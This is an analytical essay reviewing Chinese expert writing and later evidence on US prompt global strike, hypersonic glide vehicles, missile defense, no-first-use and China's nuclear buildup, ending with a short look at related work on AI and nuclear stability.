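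As with the interceptor tests, her answer works better for technology than for policy. A reader can't learn from a dissertation on heat shielding whether a glider will carry a nuclear warhead or when China's leaders would launch it.

Public disagreement among Chinese experts may also be partly intentional. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text quoted by Cunningham and Fravel, recommends sometimes letting different people "speak with different voices" because this can deter an enemy better than a single message. Foreign researchers who read Chinese journals are part of the audience for such a policy.

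### The January 2014 test

On January 9, 2014, China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle that American officials called the WU-14. Saalman had drafted her study seven months earlier, but it was published after the test, so it cannot count as a prediction. The Chinese literature she drew on had contained some warning, including a 2008 overview of boost-glide missiles by engineers at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

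She thought the new weapon could either strengthen or weaken strategic stability. If China put nuclear warheads on such gliders and kept them for retaliation, they could get past American missile defenses. The United States would then have less reason to think it could strike first and block the response. Saalman described this as making China's nuclear forces more survivable, which is slightly misleading. A glider helps a warhead reach its target after launch, but it does nothing to protect the missile from an American strike before launch.

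The other possibility she raised was that China would adopt the preemptive logic it attributed to Washington. Chinese experts regarded American gliders as first-strike weapons. If they thought about their own gliders the same way, China might plan to use them early in a war. Reports also suggested that China might mount the WU-14 on an intercontinental missile, which would make it hard for an American observer to tell a conventional launch from a nuclear one. Members of Congress had raised the same objection to conventional Trident missiles.

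The argument about preemption is weaker than the one about missile defense. Governments often consider a weapon aggressive in an enemy's hands and defensive in their own, so Chinese descriptions of American gliders are poor evidence of how China would use similar ones. Saalman presented the danger as conditional. The evidence Cunningham and Fravel collected a year later pointed more toward using gliders for retaliation. *The Science of Military Strategy* listed gliders among the ways to get nuclear missiles past defenses, and US intelligence linked China's glider research to nuclear missions.

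In her summary, Saalman mistakenly calls another Chinese weapon, the DF-21D anti-ship missile, a "hypersonic, boost-glide" system. Elsewhere in the paper she correctly describes it as a medium-range ballistic missile. Like every ballistic missile of that range, it is hypersonic, and its warhead can steer toward a ship near the end of its flight, but it does not glide for most of the way as a boost-glide vehicle does. The Congressional Research Service names a different missile, the DF-17, as the medium-range weapon with which China has deployed gliders. Saalman's mistake makes the January 2014 test look like the next step for a country that already had a boost-glide weapon. The DF-21D is good evidence of China's interest in fast, precise conventional missiles, but not of its progress with gliders.

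### A conventional attack on nuclear missiles

China's no-first-use policy leaves unclear how Beijing would respond if conventional weapons destroyed some of its nuclear missiles. A nuclear response would break the pledge, but if China kept it, China could lose its deterrent without the United States having used a nuclear weapon. Saalman explained that a nuclear response would change the meaning of the policy, because China would be judging an attack by its target instead of by the weapon used. Shared command centers for nuclear and conventional forces would make the decision harder.

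Saalman concluded that outsiders should not assume the policy was permanent. She cited a 2013 essay by Major General Yao Yunzhu of the Academy of Military Science as one sign of pressure on it. Yao insisted that China would not change its nuclear policy, but Saalman thought the essay also alluded to the effect of missile defense and prompt global strike on that policy.

Cunningham and Fravel, then political scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked military and civilian experts in Beijing this question in 2014. Some said the government had already decided how it would respond but would not make the decision public. This uncertainty might deter an attack while leaving the pledge formally intact. Several thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack had effects similar to a nuclear one, for example by spreading radiation or destroying China's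 ability to retaliate. They were less sure about an attack on command centers.

Cunningham and Fravel point out that deliberate ambiguity could convince Washington that China would drop the policy in a crisis. This could encourage the American planning for conventional preemption that the ambiguity is meant to prevent.

### Would China change its nuclear strategy?

Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its strategy of assured retaliation, under which enough weapons survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. They thought China would respond to American programs by adding missiles and warheads and allowing limited ambiguity about its no-first-use policy. Their main reason was that Chinese leaders had consistently seen nuclear weapons as useful only for deterring nuclear attack and nuclear coercion.

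They also found less alarm about prompt global strike than a reader of Saalman's paper might expect. Most of the experts ranked it below missile defense as a concern, partly because the United States was already deploying interceptors while the strike weapons were still in development. A majority did not think it made an attack on China's nuclear forces more likely or more feasible. The difficulty for an attacker was finding mobile and hidden missiles, which a faster weapon did not make easier. The arms control expert Sun Xiangli added that forces built to survive a nuclear strike could more easily survive a conventional one. Chinese military texts had been discussing how to protect nuclear forces from conventional attack since at least 2004.

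A minority worried that the weapons' speed would tempt American leaders to use them. One expert imagined the United States destroying China's nuclear missiles a few at a time, claiming each time that it had mistaken them for conventional ones. Another suggested that it might launch a limited conventional strike as a warning. Concern was greatest about prompt global strike combined with missile defense and much better surveillance, since surveillance could make it possible to find the missiles. Some interviewees said that nuclear planners in the military's General Armaments Department expected prompt global strike and missile defense to greatly affect the size and operation of China's arsenal.

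The two studies differ partly because they used different evidence. Saalman collected every article she could find on prompt global strike, so her sample consists mostly of people who considered the subject important, and it cannot show how much they worried about it compared with missile defense. Cunningham and Fravel could ask Chinese experts to compare the two, and they also read doctrinal texts and more than sixty articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science. Their evidence on the ranking of threats is stronger than Saalman's, although they could not interview planners or operators from the Second Artillery, and Chinese experts had reason to sound confident about their deterrent when speaking to foreigners.

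Saalman, like Cunningham and Fravel, did not anticipate how fast China's nuclear arsenal would grow. She thought an arms race in fast conventional weapons more likely than a nuclear "sprint to parity". Cunningham and Fravel described China's nuclear expansion as modest and thought the number of missiles able to reach the United States could plausibly rise to 100 or 200. US estimates of the whole arsenal, a broader measure, had reached 500 warheads by 2023.

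### What the United States built

In May 2014 the Congressional Research Service still described the aim of prompt global strike as it was first conceived, to hit targets anywhere in the world within an hour. Saalman had pointed out a month earlier that none of the technology then receiving significant funding could do this. The Pentagon later shifted its money toward shorter- and intermediate-range gliders for regional wars.

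The Army's Dark Eagle, which fires a conventional glider from a trailer, is the first to enter service. The Army had planned to field it in 2023, but flight tests failed in October 2021 and June 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). Forces News reported on November 30, 2026, in *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*, that the general in charge of the program had declared the first battery "fully fielded".

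The Army's published range was 1,725 miles (2,775 kilometers). In December 2025 the same general put it at 3,500 kilometers and said the missile could hit "mainland China from Guam", according to *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* (Rogoway, 2025). Even the longer figure is only about a sixth of the range needed to reach any point on Earth from a single base. At that range, the missile could reach Shanghai from Guam but not Beijing, which is about 4,000 kilometers away.

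The other services are further behind. The Navy plans to fire the same missile from destroyers and submarines, according to DefenseScoop. The Air Force tested an air-launched glider with a range of about 1,000 miles but shifted its focus to a hypersonic cruise missile after mixed results, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. expands hypersonic weapons development as operational deployment remains years away*.

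So far the weapon fits the American description of a niche capability. A battery has up to eight missiles, and in late 2025 the manufacturers were producing one a month. An Army officer said the warhead weighed under 30 pounds. Rogoway considers it suitable for soft targets such as radars and air defenses, so it would be a poor weapon against hardened missile silos. Mobile missile launchers are also fairly soft targets, but an attacker would have to find them first.

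The Chinese authors who wrote in 2011 that the United States had already deployed such weapons were about fifteen years early. The two Beijing researchers were right that the HTV-2 failures would not end American work on gliders. Chinese experts who expected Washington to make up for shorter range with forward bases anticipated the general's example of Guam. The United States is not known to be developing gliders with nuclear warheads, contrary to what a few of the articles suggested. But the Chinese label "strategic conventional weapon" fits Dark Eagle fairly well, because the authority to use it belongs to US Strategic Command, which also commands American nuclear forces.

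## Hypersonic glide vehicles, Russia and AI, 2017 to 2026

By January 2017 China had tested its hypersonic glide vehicle, by then known as the DF-ZF, seven times, but outsiders still did not know whether it would carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In *Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2017), published by SIPRI, where she had moved, Saalman looked for clues in what Chinese authors wrote about Russia. She argued that China might follow Russia in using nuclear-armed gliders to defeat American missile defenses. Her half of *Calculus on Missile Defence and Hypersonic Glide*, a chapter she shared with Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert then at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center, is a shorter version of the paper.

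### Russia in the Chinese literature

Saalman collected 1,675 Chinese texts on gliders spanning more than a decade, and 872 of them, or 52 percent, mention Russia. About a quarter of the technical studies focus on US missile defenses, and about half deal with longer-range systems such as space planes. Only 4 percent refer to strategic stability. She does not make clear whether these smaller shares apply to all the texts or only the 872. Her footnote for the 4 percent cites her 2014 study of prompt global strike, so that figure may come from the older sample.

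Russia had reportedly tested its glider on the UR-100N, an intercontinental missile, and might later mount it on the heavier RS-28. Saalman reasoned that a glider on such a missile, intended to get past American defenses, would most likely carry a nuclear warhead. Chinese authors shared Russia's objections to those defenses and followed its glider program, so she thought China might make the same choice for its own gliders. In her view, Western analysts had missed this possibility because they saw Chinese gliders only as a way to keep American forces out of a regional war.

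Saalman was right about Russia. In December 2019, its military activated two missiles of the type she had named, which the Congressional Research Service calls the SS-19, each with a nuclear-armed Avangard glider. President Putin had presented the program as a response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

But the mentions of Russia are poor evidence about China. Engineering papers often begin by reviewing foreign programs, and Russia had one of the few worth reviewing. Saalman gives no yearly figures to show that interest in Russia was growing, and she says that most of the papers mirrored American advances. If Chinese engineers had followed the country they studied most in choosing a warhead, they would have chosen conventional warheads, as the United States has.

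Saalman also thought it "more than mere coincidence" that China tested its glider in April 2016, days after a Russian test. But she noted that earlier Chinese tests had often followed American ones. With seven Chinese tests in two years, and Russia and the United States also testing, some tests were likely to fall close together.

The Chinese interest in missile defense is more relevant, but it is consistent with either nuclear or conventional warheads. A conventional glider aimed at an air base in Japan would also have to get past interceptors. Saalman found that Chinese authors did not separate regional defenses from defenses of the United States. They objected to THAAD, an American system then planned for South Korea, partly because it could improve American surveillance of Chinese missiles. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University argued that THAAD might lead China to build more nuclear warheads.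 Zhao reports that other Chinese experts threatened to attack the system, which a conventional missile could do.

A stronger argument for nuclear gliders is that China had far fewer long-range missiles than Russia, so it had more reason to make sure that each surviving warhead could get through missile defenses.

### The gliders China built

Saalman expected the first Chinese gliders to go on the DF-21 and DF-26 missiles. China instead deployed one on the DF-17, which has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers. The Pentagon suggested in 2022 that the DF-17 might also carry nuclear warheads, but dropped the suggestion from later reports. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the DF-17 out of its count of China's nuclear forces.

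The evidence on longer-range gliders is less clear. The DF-27, with a reported range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, probably has a glider option. Kristensen and colleagues call it dual-capable, meaning it can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but note that China's intercontinental missiles already cover those distances for nuclear strikes. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists the DF-27 among conventional missiles, for use against land targets and ships.

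In July 2021 China sent a glider around the world on a rocket that briefly entered orbit. It flew about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes and, according to the Pentagon, came close to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the early-warning sensors that face north. The Pentagon assessed in 2024 that China was probably developing both this system and a long-range glider to deliver nuclear weapons. Saalman's forecast may still prove correct for these weapons, but the only glider China has clearly deployed is the regional, conventional weapon Western analysts expected.

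### From a conventional attack to nuclear use

Saalman worried that gliders could help turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. If China put both conventional and nuclear gliders on similar missiles, an enemy might not know which it faced. In 2017 this was plausible but not established. The better example of this uncertainty today is the DF-26, a ballistic missile with about 300 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads among them. Some analysts think crews can switch its warhead even after loading the missile on its launcher.

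In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton argues that ambiguity about whether a missile is nuclear may be more dangerous before launch than in flight, partly because it can last much longer and give governments time to act on a mistake. For example, American forces might see DF-26 crews preparing a conventional strike on Guam, mistake the missiles for nuclear ones, and attack them.

Saalman then drew on another, earlier argument by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, about command centers that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the United States bombed such a center to stop conventional missiles from hitting its ships, China would also lose some of its ability to order nuclear retaliation, and its leaders might think that an attack on their nuclear force had begun. Strategists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Saalman acknowledged that it may also deter the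 United States from attacking.

The mechanism is plausible, but Saalman described the shared location of Chinese command centers as "assumed". Later evidence is mixed. One DF-26 brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. But *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute which concludes that nuclear orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. That would bypass the joint commands that run conventional campaigns, but it would not protect a shared base or brigade from attack.

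Saalman's suggestion that field commanders might gain more authority to launch was conjecture. She based it on the new standing of the Rocket Force, which had replaced the Second Artillery, and on phrases in China's 2015 defense white paper such as "you fight your way and I fight my way". That phrase is a maxim of Mao Zedong's about refusing to fight on the enemy's terms and does not deal with nuclear launch authority. In April 2026 China told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its nuclear command was "highly centralized".

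The last step was also speculative. Li Bin distinguishes nuclear weapons, which governments keep mainly for coercion or bargaining, from conventional weapons, which they expect to use. Saalman found that Chinese authors wrote about gliders as weapons to be used. She feared that this attitude would persist if China gave gliders nuclear warheads, and so weaken the taboo on nuclear use. She gave no example of this happening. The United States has used B-52 bombers in several conventional wars while also assigning them nuclear missions, and this has not led it to use nuclear weapons.

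The Congressional Research Service notes that if both sides have fast weapons for attacking important targets, each may believe it has to strike first. This danger does not depend on habits or delegation.

### Two readings of "rapid response"

China's 2015 white paper listed "rapid response" among the capabilities it wanted for its nuclear force, along with strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration and survivability. In *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015), an article for The Diplomat, Zhao considered two meanings of "rapid response". The first was that China, which was thought to plan on retaliating days or even a week after an attack, might simply want to retaliate sooner. The "more aggressive reading" was launch on warning, in which China would fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy warheads landed.

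Saalman replied that the phrase could "just as easily" refer to prompt global strike. The phrase appeared in about a quarter of the texts she surveyed, usually near discussions of space weapons or fast conventional strikes. In the white paper, it came between missile penetration and survivability, and she thought this placement might connect it with gliders and space planes.

Counting uses of "rapid response" cannot establish what the white paper meant by it. Chinese engineers used the phrase when describing American programs, including the Affordable Rapid Response Missile Demonstrator, so it would be common in writing on fast missiles whatever it meant in official nuclear policy. Its position in a list is also weak evidence. According to Zhao, defense white papers had used the phrase for nuclear forces since 2004, about ten years before China's first glider test.

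Later Chinese texts support a connection with nuclear readiness. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for nuclear retaliation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The November 2025 white paper again lists rapid response, along with early warning and missile penetration, in its passage on China's "lean and effective nuclear force system".

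China has also built much of what launch on warning would require. The Pentagon estimated that China likely had five early-warning satellites in early 2025, and says the Rocket Force practices what it calls an "early warning counterstrike". In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional.

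Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this amounts to a formal change of policy. Early warning could also support missile defense or give mobile launchers time to disperse, an alternative Zhao had recommended in 2015. China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026. Such a force could launch on warning only after a period of tension long enough for crews to attach the warheads.

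The two readings are largely compatible. Kulacki (2015), in *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure*, found that Chinese planners wanted early warning and the ability to launch on warning because they feared American missile defense and prompt global strike. On this account, Saalman identified an important part of the threat and Zhao identified a possible Chinese response to it.

That response creates a risk that hardly existed in 2010, when China could not detect an American launch. China may now detect a launch without knowing what warhead the missile carries or where it is headed. Zhao estimated that China's leaders would have at most 15 minutes to decide.

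### No first use and a larger arsenal

In the 2017 paper, Saalman warned that nuclear-armed gliders could change China's "postural bedrock of no first use", which American missile defense and prompt global strike were already eroding. The more cautious book chapter suggests that they could change how experts interpret the policy. Neither version explains why a nuclear glider would make first use more likely. If China kept such weapons for retaliation, they would make it easier for China to wait for an enemy to strike first.

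China's November 2025 white paper repeats its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from it. They also report that Chinese officials have said privately that China could use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule. It is also unclear whether launch on warning would break the pledge. Cunningham and Fravel classed it as a first-use posture, while the Chinese term "counterstrike" implies retaliation.

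The larger change has been in the size of China's nuclear arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, roughly three times as many as the Pentagon reported in 2020. Since March 2020 it has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, plus 30 for older liquid-fuel ones. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported slower production in 2024. China has so far expanded its nuclear force mainly with ballistic missiles, which in large numbers can overwhelm a defense without gliding around it.

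Some features of the buildup fit a reaction to American weapons. The new silo fields are beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles, and with more missiles, more would survive a first strike. Kristensen and colleagues list survival and missile defense among the probable motives, but they also list national prestige and the wish to be a world-class military power.

In *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup*, Zhao (2024) puts more weight on China's domestic politics. He argues that the expansion results from major shifts in how the country's leaders make decisions, as well as from outside changes, and that foreign analysts do not yet understand these shifts well. In the 2017 chapter, he explained Chinese policy mostly through fear of missile defense, including some "serious misperceptions" about it.

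The timing favors Zhao's later account. Chinese experts had worried about missile defense and prompt global strike for well over a decade before the silo construction began, and the United States had not yet fielded a long-range glider. A long-standing fear can explain why China wanted a safer deterrent, but not why it expanded its arsenal so suddenly. A change in what Chinese leaders wanted from nuclear weapons could explain the timing, although their secrecy makes this hard to confirm. If Zhao is right, limits on American interceptors would remove one reason for the buildup without necessarily stopping it.

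### Options for talks

Saalman considered four responses to the competition in gliders. She thought the first, a ban or limits on testing, would fail because gliders gave China leverage against a stronger American military. The second, an arms race, was already emerging, but she doubted that it served the United States, which had budget deficits and no clear plan for its own gliders. The other two were official talks among China, Russia and the United States, and wider exchanges that could include countries such as India, Japan, Germany and Israel.

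She preferred trilateral talks, with the wider exchanges held afterwards or at the same time. Military, technical and political experts would work through possible crises together. In a larger group, each country would also be less likely to feel singled out. Because existing gliders had a conventional role, governments could begin with a less sensitive subject than nuclear forces, though they would lose that advantage if gliders came to carry nuclear warheads, as she forecast.

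China usually objected that its arsenal was too small for talks with Russia and the United States. Saalman expected this objection to weaken as China's forces grew. But Zhao's half of the chapter shows why China and Russia might not act together in such talks. Russian experts privately worried about Chinese missiles that could reach Russia, and Russia was helping China's rival India develop missiles. Saalman had also hoped for talks before any of the three countries deployed gliders, but Russia deployed them less than three years after her paper.

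### What carried over into her work on AI

Saalman used the same kind of survey to study artificial intelligence. For "Fear of false negatives", her April 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she examined 904 Chinese technical texts. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack, while American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese concern is consistent with the fear of a disarming strike in her earlier studies. She later edited the East Asian volume of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019).

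Her February 2026 SIPRI study is more clearly linked to her work on missile defense and gliders. Saalman again relies on technical and media reports where governments disclose little, and argues that these reveal more about weapons than official statements do. She again finds that Chinese researchers study American systems to counter them or develop similar ones. The study also discusses China's use of AI to improve the guidance and maneuvering of gliders.

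The concern about retaliation recurs in a 2018 Tsinghua University report that she discusses. According to the report, AI could help the United States track mobile missile launchers, and AI need only weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation to upset the balance between major powers. The difficulty of finding those launchers had reassured most of the experts Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014.
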